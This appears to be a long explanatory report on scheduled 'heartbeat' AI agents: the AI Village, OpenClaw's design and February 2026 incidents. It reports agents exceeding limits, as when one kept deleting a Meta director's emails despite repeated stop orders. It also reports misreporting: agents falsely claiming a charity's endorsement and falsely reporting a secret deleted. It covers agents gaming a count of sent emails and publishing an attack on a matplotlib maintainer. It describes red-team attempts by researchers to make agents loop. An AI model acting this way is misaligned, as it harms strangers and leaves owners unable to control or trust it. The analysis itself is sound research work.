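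The December instructions contained no such ban, and the bug reports returned. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Gemini agents cataloged computer faults until Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told them that most were their own input errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to people about philosophy, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on clearing their inboxes.

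This split resembles the one Szeider found, with Claude models reflecting and OpenAI models doing practical work. But in his opening message Binksmith had suggested clearing the inboxes, so the two GPT agents were partly following an instruction. The agents also read one another's messages, so their choices weren't independent.

### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave ten agents a new goal for the week, to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. He also advised them to pursue different ideas in parallel.

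Several of the agents chose to send thank-you emails. According to the machine-written summary, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The recipients included maintainers of free software, craft bloggers and well-known figures such as Linus Torvalds and Geoffrey Hinton. By Christmas Day, the tally was 157 acts, but the only confirmed positive response in the summary came from a chair-caning business in Canada.

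Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent to Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. The agent ran out of time three times, after typing the address, after adding the subject and after writing the body. Each time, it left a note listing what remained, and the next run continued from there. Six minutes after its first note, it reported that it had sent the email.

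The agent's notes carried the task from run to run without losing anything, but in those that Willison reproduces, the agent never considers whether Pike would want the email. To prove that it had completed the task, it checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It had sent the same kind of email to Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14 and Guido van Rossum at 10:28, before emailing Pike at 10:43.

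These logs match the broad outline of the machine-written summary, but the summary leaves out Pike, whose furious public response drew attention to the project. It times the complaints from van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov at 18:10. If that is UTC, as the other times suggest, van Rossum's reply would have come 18 minutes before the agent wrote to him. The summary's introduction also mentions "hundreds" of emails, more than its own running total supports. Willison's account gives the goal as "Do random acts of kindness" and omits the request for as many as possible.

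According to AI Digest, van Rossum replied, "Stop." Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to discuss this with the others.

Willison objected to the experiment's design more than to the agents' mistakes. He thought a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and Sage had let software send unsolicited email without human review. Binksmith replied that the agents needed accounts so that Sage could test them on real-world tasks, and that they hadn't emailed many people until recently. He said Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited email and probably should have done so sooner. He expected the time wasted to be minimal. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith still saw value in observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

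Sage had a warning in November, when Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* appeared on its site. The article describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to promote a tool for people in poverty and a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false claims. Heifer International, a charity, had turned down the poverty tool, but the agents cited the charity as an endorser and later claimed it was using the tool. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 could find real addresses, which made the same behavior more of a nuisance.

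On 26 December, Binksmith banned unsolicited email. The agents began turning to comments and code contributions on GitHub, and Binksmith soon extended the ban to those too. According to AI Digest, the agents stopped after each ban. They then wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a form for people to request help.

### How a count replaces a goal

An act of kindness succeeds only if the recipient values it, and an agent can't observe that directly. A reply may take days or never come, while a mail program confirms immediately that a message was sent. The agents therefore used the number of messages sent as a stand-in for kindness. GPT-5.2 put "no reply needed" in the subject line of one email, which made it less likely to get the confirmation that Binksmith had required.

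Email also let an agent add to its count quickly. Claude Opus 4.5's three emails on Christmas morning were about 15 minutes apart. If 157 acts had brought one confirmed thank-you, an agent working at that pace would need about 39 hours for each act that met Binksmith's rule, but by its own count it would complete four an hour. The figures are rough because the tally comes from a machine-written summary, but they show why an agent that measures its progress within a single run would favor its own count.

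Persistent memory then keeps the count going. A note that reads "Act #3 complete" suggests act 4 as the next step and gives the agent no reason to check whether the first three did any good. This differs from goal drift because the agents were counting emails from the first day.

A number in the instructions doesn't stop agents from substituting an easier goal, and in this case it probably encouraged them to. Agents can replace even an easily measured goal with an easier one. Kozobarich describes a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders in which the agents could have judged their work by the money raised. Rules against contacting strangers made outreach harder, but even within those rules the agents put more effort into proving that the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors.

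A stand-in goal can also make an agent stop too early. Kozobarich reports that agents sometimes declared a task complete without checking whether the result was any good, and that one agent led others to stop by announcing that it was finishing for the day.

Suppose Maria added "keep our clients happy" to her agent's instructions. The agent can't measure happiness from her mailbox, so it could count friendly messages sent instead and raise that number every half hour. If the instruction were "Answer every client within one working day", the agent could check whether any client was still waiting for an answer and, if none were, end the run without sending a message.

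### Prompts, tools or the model

The results may reflect the prompts and tools more than any inclination of the models. Szeider's agents wrote essays and plans and studied themselves after he asked them to explore and gave them a notebook. Binksmith gave his agents mail accounts and asked for as many acts as possible, and they sent mass email. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which was told it could do what it wanted. It studied itself when it had only a notebook and usually summarized files when it had a folder of records.

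Prompts can also produce behavior that looks like a fixed trait of one family of models. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that simple instructions to attend to their own processing led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to claim to have subjective experiences. GPT-5 and o3 never made their own nature their main subject in Szeider's runs, but OpenAI's models might do so with a different prompt.

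However, the prompts and tools can't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. In Kozachek and Srivastava's tests, production ranged from 0% to 90% of runs across models given identical prompts, folders and tools. Rewording the open prompts for two models changed their rates a great deal, from 30% to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B, but each model kept producing the same kind of output. Llama's files were always filler, while Qwen2.5 7B wrote few files, none of them filler.

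In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such differences between models by having two copies of the same model debate each other. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, so that similar replies lie close together. The conversations began in the same region, but each model's conversations moved toward a different region. This happened even when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones.

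Their main measure of separation is less convincing than these paths. For a model $A$ and its nearest neighbor $B$, it divides the average squared distance between their final replies by the spread of $A$'s own. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $D$ is the distance between the two centers, the score is

$$S=\frac{W_A+W_B+D^2}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B+D^2}{W_A}.$$

Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula gives more than 1 if $B$'s replies vary at all. Two models with the same center and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models they list score below 2. Repeated conversations that end in similar places are better evidence that the model matters.

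The prompt and tools therefore largely determine which actions are available and how readily an agent takes them, while the model affects which of those actions it favors. Only some of those preferences carry over to a new environment. Kozachek and Srivastava ranked the models by how often they produced something, and the rankings were similar in the folders of records and in a nearly empty folder, with a correlation of 0.79. For how often the models read the available files, the correlation was only 0.19, although the nearly empty folder had just two files to measure this by. An owner who wants to know what an agent will do with a loose instruction therefore has to test it with the files and tools it will have.

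## The heartbeat design that spread with OpenClaw

The agents in the AI Village worked the hours that Sage set. In early 2026, OpenClaw let anyone with a computer run an agent that woke by itself. OpenClaw connects a language model of the owner's choice to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and stores the agent's files on the owner's machine.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) date OpenClaw's introduction to November 2025 in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. The project went through the names Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot within a few months. Evidence of how widely it spread is indirect. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, but Wilson and colleagues give a figure of just over 200,000 "human-verified"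 agents.

### What happens every half hour

Clawdbot's January 2026 documentation, *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, describes the original mechanism. Every 30 minutes, the harness sends the model a fixed prompt as if the owner had typed it. The model can make tool calls, as in any other run. It then either writes an alert, which the harness sends to the chat app the owner used last, or replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness discards. If the agent is busy, the harness skips the heartbeat and tries again later.

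Each heartbeat runs in the main session, the same transcript that holds the owner's conversation with the agent. If Maria mentions at 10:15 that she has already phoned the client, the agent can take this into account at the 10:30 heartbeat without a note. But the model has to read the whole conversation at every check. OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 puts this at about 100,000 tokens per heartbeat, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session, which had become an option by then. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens, compared with at most 240,000 with fresh sessions. Whatever the agent reads during a heartbeat also stays in the transcript, where it can affect later answers to the owner.

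The owner writes a checklist for the agent in a text file, HEARTBEAT.md. The documentation's example has three items: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in briefly with the owner during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. The documentation recommends keeping the list very short because the model reads it at every heartbeat.

By April, the harness skipped the run if the file contained only headings and blank lines. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains nothing else, so an agent with the unedited file makes no heartbeat calls until someone adds a task. Deleting the file doesn't stop the heartbeats. The harness keeps calling the model, which then has no checklist and chooses its own actions, so an owner who deletes the file gives the agent more freedom.

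The rule for discarding replies can also suppress a real alert. The harness looks for HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of a reply and discards the whole reply if the remaining text is short. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), in a copy that dates each line, shows that the limit rose from 30 characters to 300 on 12 January 2026. Under the old limit, a harmless remark such as "I checked the inbox and the calendar and found nothing new" would have reached the owner. But a real alert can also fit within 300 characters. If Maria's agent wrote "The client wants to move the 14:00 meeting to 11:00, when you have the accountant. HEARTBEAT_OK", the harness would now discard the warning. The instructions forbid adding the code to an alert, so this happens only when the model makes a mistake.

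### Files the agent can rewrite

According to Shapira and colleagues, the harness adds five files besides the checklist on every turn: AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona), TOOLS.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md. The agent keeps its long-term memory in MEMORY.md and a separate log for each day. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page about some of the same agents, instead reports that the harness adds only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md automatically, and that the agent opens SOUL.md and the memory files itself, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. On this account, an agent can miss its persona or memory by neglecting to open a file.

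The agent can edit HEARTBEAT.md like its other files, so it can give itself standing tasks. According to the documentation, it may do this "if you ask it to". The AGENTS.md template in OpenClaw's repository already contains that permission: "You are free to edit HEARTBEAT.md with a short checklist or reminders."

From mid-January, the heartbeat prompt also instructed the model to follow HEARTBEAT.md strictly, which gives notes the agent writes there the same authority as the owner's instructions. If Maria's agent added "Check whether the printer has replied" to the file, that instruction would still apply after the printer had sent its quote, until someone removed it.

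An agent could pursue a long task by listing the next steps in HEARTBEAT.md and doing some of them at each heartbeat. Shapira and colleagues expected this pattern but very rarely saw it. Their agents usually asked for detailed instructions instead. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to start in their early version of OpenClaw, but the agents did not begin to work this way after an upgrade on 10 February.

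Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 runs each and the same HEARTBEAT.md. Four of the agents differed only in SOUL.md. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one with a talkative, explanatory persona averaged 261. The experiment can't show how well a file governs harder choices, because it had only one agent per persona and length is easy to control. But it suggests that an agent can change its behavior in every later run by rewriting such a file. The researchers denied all thirteen agents write access to SOUL.md for this reason.

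### Heartbeats and cron jobs

OpenClaw also has cron jobs. Clawdbot's *Cron vs Heartbeat*, a guide from January 2026, recommends a heartbeat for routine monitoring and a cron job for anything that needs an exact time or its own session.

| | Heartbeat | Isolated cron job |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | About every 30 minutes, later if the agent is busy | An exact time, in a chosen time zone |
| Session | The owner's conversation | A new one for each run |
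| Earlier conversation | All that the session still holds | None |
| Work per run | The whole checklist | One task |
| Output | An alert, unless the reply is HEARTBEAT_OK | The result, with a summary in the main session |

A cron job can also use the main session. It then adds a message to the conversation, such as "Time for a project health check", and the agent deals with it at the next heartbeat.

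Under these rules, Maria's half-hourly check of her mail and calendar would be a heartbeat. A summary at seven each morning would be an isolated cron job, and so would a weekly analysis that needs a more powerful model. "Remind me in 20 minutes to call the printer" would be a cron job that runs once and deletes itself.

The guide also recommends heartbeats to save money, since one heartbeat can do the work of five isolated jobs, but they are cheaper only while the conversation is short. By the project's later figures, five isolated runs would use 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in total, while one heartbeat with a full history would use 100,000. These figures exclude the tokens needed to read the mail and any discount for text the provider has recently processed, but the difference is large enough to make the guide's advice unreliable for an owner with a long conversation.

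The stronger argument for a heartbeat is that the agent can see from the conversation what its owner has been doing. An isolated job that finds the client's message at 10:30 has no record that Maria phoned him at 10:15 unless the agent has written this in a file. A weather report or a backup doesn't need the conversation.

### Conflicting instructions

The prompt changed several times in January. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), it was the single word HEARTBEAT at the start of the month. A week later, it was an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md, "consider outstanding tasks" and check on the model's human from time to time during the day.

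In a shared session, "outstanding tasks" could mean anything the owner had ever mentioned. If Maria had once wondered aloud about redesigning her website, the agent might reasonably ask about it every half hour. Clawdbot's *fix* (2026), made in mid-January, replaced the phrase with "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." According to a code comment, the prompt should not encourage the model to invent or rehash "open loops" from earlier conversation.

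The same change made the harness discard an alert if it was identical to the last one delivered and less than 24 hours had passed since that delivery. Another comment gives the reason as "nagging". But the program compares exact text, so "The client wants 11:00" and "Your client has asked for 11:00" would both reach Maria. The check can also discard a useful reminder. If she missed the first message about a broken server, an identical one wouldn't reach her until the next day.

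The AGENTS.md template, by contrast, encourages the agent to act on its own initiative. On 22 December 2025, Steinberger had added a section on heartbeats to OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025), with the stated goal that new agents should check in two to four times a day, "not just HEARTBEAT_OK". The section, headed "Be Proactive!", tells the agent to "use heartbeats productively" instead of replying HEARTBEAT_OK every time. It suggests checking mail, calendar and mentions in rotation, and working unprompted on memory, code and documents. Two weeks later, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2026) added regular reviews of the agent's long-term memory. The late January version prints the strict prompt directly below the instruction to use heartbeats productively.

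The two are compatible in principle. If the agent should speak up two to four times a day, 44 to 46 of its 48 heartbeats should still end in HEARTBEAT_OK. But at each heartbeat the model has to decide whether to speak up, and for that it needs to know what it did earlier that day. The template has the agent record its checks in a file for this purpose. If the agent neglects the file, it has only the instruction not to stay silent every time to guide it.

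The harness's two filters also don't cover unprompted work, because they apply only to messages. An agent can reorganize its memory, edit three documents and reply HEARTBEAT_OK, and the owner will see the same thing as if it had done nothing. The template does require the agent to ask before it sends email or posts in public, so the hidden work should stay on the owner's machine.

The January change gives a reason for the new wording but no count of needless alerts before and after it. Kozachek and Srivastava's tests of reworded prompts make a large effect plausible. The project later chose the strict wording. By October 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described the prompt as "intentionally narrow" and left it to owners to turn on proactive behavior. By then, the heartbeat had itself become an ordinary scheduled job.

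### How other programs changed the design

nanobot separates the decision to act from the action. Every 30 minutes, its harness sends the model the contents of HEARTBEAT.md and a tool that accepts only "skip" or "run". If the model chooses "run", a second stage carries out the tasks with the agent's full set of tools. If the model answers in prose and never calls the tool, the harness treats this as "skip". OpenClaw does the reverse and delivers any reply without HEARTBEAT_OK as an alert. A formatting error therefore produces a needless message in OpenClaw and a missed task in nanobot.

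In the documentation's code, the first-stage model receives only the checklist, not the mailbox, the time or when a task last ran, so this stage filters less than it seems to. For an item such as "Scan inbox for urgent emails", the right answer is always "run". The second stage has no equivalent of HEARTBEAT_OK and sends the owner every result, so Maria could receive "No urgent emails" every half hour. The separate decision is useful for a list of tasks that end, because the agent ticks off each one and later heartbeats skip it.

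IronClaw is even more likely to stay silent. It discards any reply that contains HEARTBEAT_OK anywhere, however long, so "I can't reply HEARTBEAT_OK because the server is down" never reaches the owner. After three failed runs in a row, it also turns the heartbeat off and records this only in a log, so an owner who doesn't check the log can't tell a broken heartbeat from one with nothing to report.

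Paperclip uses heartbeats for teams of agents organized like a company. On waking, each agent receives or fetches its assignments, the company's goals and its remaining budget. It chooses a task, works on it, reports and goes idle. In the documentation's examples, the chief executive wakes every hour, a marketing agent every 15 minutes and an engineer every three minutes. The scheduler allows no interval shorter than 30 seconds and never starts a new run for an agent whose previous run is still going.

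Paperclip's documentation argues that continuous agents have no natural stopping point and can loop forever at uncontrolled cost, while separate runs can be paused, logged and checked against a budget. As with a step limit, ending each run doesn't stop a loop that continues in the next one, but the budget does, because an agent that exceeds its monthly limit stays paused until a person intervenes. Paperclip's agents also look for work when they have none. An engineer agent with no assignment tries to claim an open task, and the chief executive agent creates new initiatives. This suits a team with a backlog, but it means that finding nothing to do is no longer a normal result of a run.

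Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the version in Hermes, the company's agent. The owner gives a session one recurring instruction, such as "Check the deployment and report meaningful changes" every ten minutes. If the timer fires while the agent is working, the harness holds the heartbeat until the turn ends and delivers any message from the owner first. Otherwise, a heartbeat could arrive in the middle of a task and the model might take it as a change of plan. Missed heartbeats merge into one, so after two hours of uninterrupted work on a ten-minute schedule, the agent gets a single prompt instead of twelve.

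The prompt in Hermes includes what Nous Research calls a "don't-invent-work guard", an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The agent still writes a reply in that case. In the documentation's example, it checks on a software test and writes that the test is still running, with "Nothing to report yet." In chat apps, the agent can return a marker that makes the harness send nothing, but the model has to choose to return it.

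### When most runs find nothing

All these rules try to prevent the same mistake, and simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to make rare enough. Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day and only one of those runs needs action. It detects that one 95% of the time, and in each of the other 47 runs it has a 1% chance of acting needlessly. On an average day, it takes $47\times0.01=0.47$ needless actions and $1\times0.95=0.95$ justified ones. The needless share is

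$$\frac{0.47}{0.47+0.95}\approx0.33.$$

The agent makes the right choice in about 99% of its runs, but a third of its actions are needless. Over 30 days, it takes about 14 needless actions and 28 or 29 justified ones, and misses one or two it should have taken.

In general, for $n$ runs of which $k$ need action, a needless-action rate $f$ and a detection rate $s$, the needless share is

$$\frac{f(n-k)}{f(n-k)+sk}.$$

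The error rate applies to 47 runs and the detection rate to one, so a small change in $f$ matters far more than a small change in $s$. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other figures above.

| | Needless actions in 30 days | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14 | 33% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 14 | 32% |
| Needless-action rate falls to 0.5% | 7 | 20% |
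| Needless-action rate falls to 0.1% | 1.4 | 5% |
| Needless-action rate rises to 5% | 71 | 71% |
| Agent wakes every 10 minutes | 43 | 60% |
| Agent wakes only from 09:00 to 22:00 | 7.5 | 21% |

The last two rows still assume that one run a day needs action, so waking more often adds needless actions as well as model calls.

The same model would seem much more reliable as an ordinary assistant. If Maria sent it 48 messages a day and 47 of them needed action, a 1% rate would produce one needless action in 100 days. A good record in conversation is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave on a timer.

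Short tests don't help much either. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of quiet runs has a 60% chance of getting through 50 of them without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an owner would need about 300 quiet runs in a row without a mistake, which would take more than six days of heartbeats.

The 1% rate is an assumption. Maldaner and colleagues' tasks in which the awaited event never comes don't give a rate per run, because each task involved many checks. Errors also cluster. If the agent misreads a newsletter as urgent at 09:00, it may well do so again at 09:30, because the newsletter is still there. The monthly average could stay at 14 while most of the needless actions fell on two or three days.

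A second check before the agent acts could reduce needless actions. If it rejected 90% of needless actions and approved 95% of justified ones, the share of actions that are needless would fall from 33% to about 5%, but missed events would roughly double to three a month. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if the same model reads the same transcript twice.

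The other remedy is to have an ordinary program rule out quiet runs before calling the model. By April, OpenClaw did this for checklists with no task due. If a program called Maria's agent only when her mail or calendar had changed, say in 10 half-hours out of 48, the same 1% would produce fewer than three needless actions a month. The real figure would probably be higher, because the program removes the easy cases, and the model is more likely to act needlessly on a new message that needs no answer than on an empty inbox.

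## Heartbeat agents among real people in early 2026

In three cases from February 2026, heartbeat agents had access to real mail, servers or websites. In the first, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. In the second, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. In the third, an OpenClaw agent deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

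In at least two of the three cases, people made some of the decisions that led to the harm. Harm is *human-initiated* if a person asked for the harmful action, and *agent-initiated* if the agent chose it unasked. Suppose Maria's agent deletes a client's contract. If a stranger wrote to the agent and asked for the deletion, the harm is human-initiated, although the agent should have refused. If the agent decided at a 03:00 heartbeat that the file was clutter, the harm is agent-initiated. It is also agent-initiated if Maria asked the agent to tidy her files and it chose to delete the contract, even though her request started the run. Judging a case therefore requires knowing both what started the run and who chose the harmful action.

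### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on isolated virtual machines. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the open model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had a Discord server, email accounts and unrestricted use of a shell, the command line that controls a computer. The researchers, most of whom did not own the agents, were encouraged to look for ways to make them fail, and they found at least ten serious security breaches.

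OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. The study didn't follow this advice, so its results are better evidence about agents exposed to strangers than about agents that only their owners can message.

In one incident, a researcher and an agent named Ash caused harm together. The researcher, who didn't own Ash, emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, but after she kept pressing, it raised the possibility of resetting the whole mail account. She asked for the reset and approved it both times Ash checked with her. The reset destroyed the mail setup on Ash's machine, and Ash's owner had to reinstall it by hand, but the secret stayed on the mail provider's server.

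The researcher started and approved this, so the harm is mostly human-initiated. Ash came up with a drastic method and falsely reported that the secret was gone. It was right to ask for confirmation, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of its owner.

### Four attempts to start a loop

The looping tests grew out of a false alarm. The owner of two agents thought they were answering each other endlessly on their own, panicked, and shut down Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

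The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose. A non-owner first asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped, which was a sensible way to apply the request's stopping rule.

The researcher next tried to trap Ash in a loop by asking it to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and then watch that file for signs that it had gone stale, so every check would change the file being checked. Ash avoided the loop by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it. It started both in the background, with no condition for stopping either, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes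 that would be hard to shut down later. It left the two programs running and offered to build a version for more files.

Background programs like these use few resources to poll, but they keep running after the conversation that produced them ends. A step limit on the run would not have caught them, since the run ended normally and appeared to succeed. Turning off the heartbeat would not stop them either. To stop them, an owner would have to know they existed, and here a non-owner had asked for them.

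In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages in the channel for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash described the mistake exactly but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange.

Finally, the non-owner told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This instruction had no stopping point, because every reply called for another. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux created a cron job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

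Shapira and colleagues first reported that this lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In their revision, they say it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their relay jobs themselves. The revision is probably right. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* collects corrections made by checking the paper against the agents' logs, and the token count also fits an hour better. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens would average only about 139 per half-hour, far too few for a model that reads several instruction files on every turn. Even 60,000 tokens is less than OpenClaw's estimate for one heartbeat in a long session.

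The original figure of nine days made it seem that two agents would keep talking until a person intervened. The corrected figure of one hour shows instead that they could end an exchange even though their instructions gave them no reason to. The finding about background programs still stands, because Ash's two scripts still have no stopping condition in the revised account.

### How rarely the agents acted unasked

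Shapira and colleagues report that people started most of the agents' actions, though much of the paper is about looping and security breaches. The agents usually asked for instructions instead of using their heartbeats to pursue a task. Even Ash did this, although it had instructions to act autonomously. Agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owner told them to.

The faulty scheduling before the February upgrade explains some of this, since an agent that doesn't wake can't take the initiative. When a cron job failed, someone would restart it or wake the agent with a message telling it to check its mail. But the fault doesn't explain why an agent that was already awake and had a task would stop and ask what to do next.

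These agents therefore did too much for strangers and too little on their own. They may have responded mainly to whoever was writing to them, so a stranger who sent many messages could get a lot from an agent that did almost nothing between messages.

Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) describes more active agents. It counts 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, and Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on autonomous agents together. According to the page, no researcher had prompted these texts. This is compatible with the paper, since an agent can write an unrequested essay during a run that a person started. Szeider's agents behaved similarly when given a notebook and no task. But it is hard to establish that a text was unprompted, as the false alarm with Flux showed, and many of the 707 edits were daily logs and other routine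 notes.

The most useful result for an ordinary owner may be a minor one that involved no attack. An agent told to "check your email and respond when appropriate" kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to treat a message as dealt with. Its instructions were changed first to have it devise its own way of tracking replies, and later to restrict it to unread mail. It took several days to get the instructions right.

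The final rule is more reliable because the mail program keeps the record, so the agent can't lose it through compaction or a bad note. But if Maria opened a client's message on her phone before the next heartbeat, her agent would treat the message as dealt with.

Ash also kept replying after it had apparently decided to stop. A researcher whose name it had published without consent kept demanding larger amends, and Ash deleted names from its memory files and agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to filter incoming messages, so each new person who wrote to it set off another reply. A model's decision to stop lasts only until the next trigger unless the harness enforces it.

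### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

MJ Rathbun's owner had given it wider scope, letting it work on the public code of other people's projects. In February, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib, a Python charting library, slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that "AI agents aren’t welcome contributors."

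The project required a person to be involved in every code contribution, to reduce the work for its volunteers. Shambaugh adds in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had found the improvement himself, and spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have spent making the change, because he wanted to teach a newcomer, and an agent could not benefit from that. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine and was not worth having.

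At that point nobody had claimed the agent, and Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have ordered the attack or instructed the agent in its persona file, SOUL.md, to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have chosen the attack itself. He imagined an owner who described the agent as a specialist in scientific code and left in OpenClaw's default lines, which include "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". If the agent took the rejection as an attack on its purpose, an indignant blog post could fit both instructions. The default file also invites the agent to rewrite it, so the persona could have changed without the owner's involvement.

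This account is plausible, and Shambaugh claims no more than that. But OpenClaw's template for operating instructions requires an agent to ask before posting in public, so either Rathbun's owner had removed or waived that rule, or the agent broke it. In the first case, the owner made the attack possible without necessarily wanting it.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference who ordered the attack, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people and leave no trace. He also argues that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites, while this agent carried it out. A commenter on his post replied that it matters a great deal who ordered the attack, and that an owner wouldn't have needed to ask for a "hit piece" because a request for an emotional argument against discrimination would have produced the same text.

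The commenter is right that it matters, at least for prevention, whether the agent or its owner thought up the attack. Requiring the owner's approval before publication would stop an attack the agent thought up, as long as the owner objected. It would not stop an owner who wanted the attack. That depends on being able to trace the agent to a person.

### What the operator explained

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's post *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the operator calls the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. This standing goal requires the agent to deal with strangers who may turn it down.

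The operator ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so no personal data could leak. The isolation did not protect the people the agent wrote to. The operator also switched between models from several providers so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made it harder for any provider to notice a problem, and makes it harder for outsiders to tell which model wrote the post.

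The clearest evidence about supervision is that the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared, or 288 heartbeats at OpenClaw's default interval. The operator did not explain why. Either the operator had read the post and decided to leave the agent on, or the agent was publishing under its own name for almost a week with nobody checking. In both cases, it remains unclear who chose to write the post.

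The agent could have learned that Shambaugh had closed its request through a scheduled check, a notification or a message from the operator, but which one remains unproven. The anonymous operator also has an obvious reason to blame the software. 404 Media is more broadly sceptical because people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, and it calls Rathbun an "alleged" agent. The case is best described as possibly agent-initiated harm under a broad mandate, with very little supervision afterwards.

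The post affected Shambaugh regardless of who was responsible for it. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post and not his. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

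### Summer Yue's inbox

The beginning of Yue's case is better documented, because she published her instruction and her messages to the agent, both of which Willison (2026) reproduces. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to check a second inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same procedure had worked on what she called her toy inbox, for weeks according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

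The agent began deleting emails from the real inbox. Its commands, visible in Yue's screenshot, included one to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a keep list. A comment in another command read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 18:00 Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it to stop it by hand.

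Accounts of the damage vary. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete them. The visible command moved mail to the trash, so some or all of it may have been recoverable.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The toy inbox was too small to fill the context window, so she could not have discovered the problem there, however long she used it. A test for this failure has to give the agent enough material to trigger compaction at least once.

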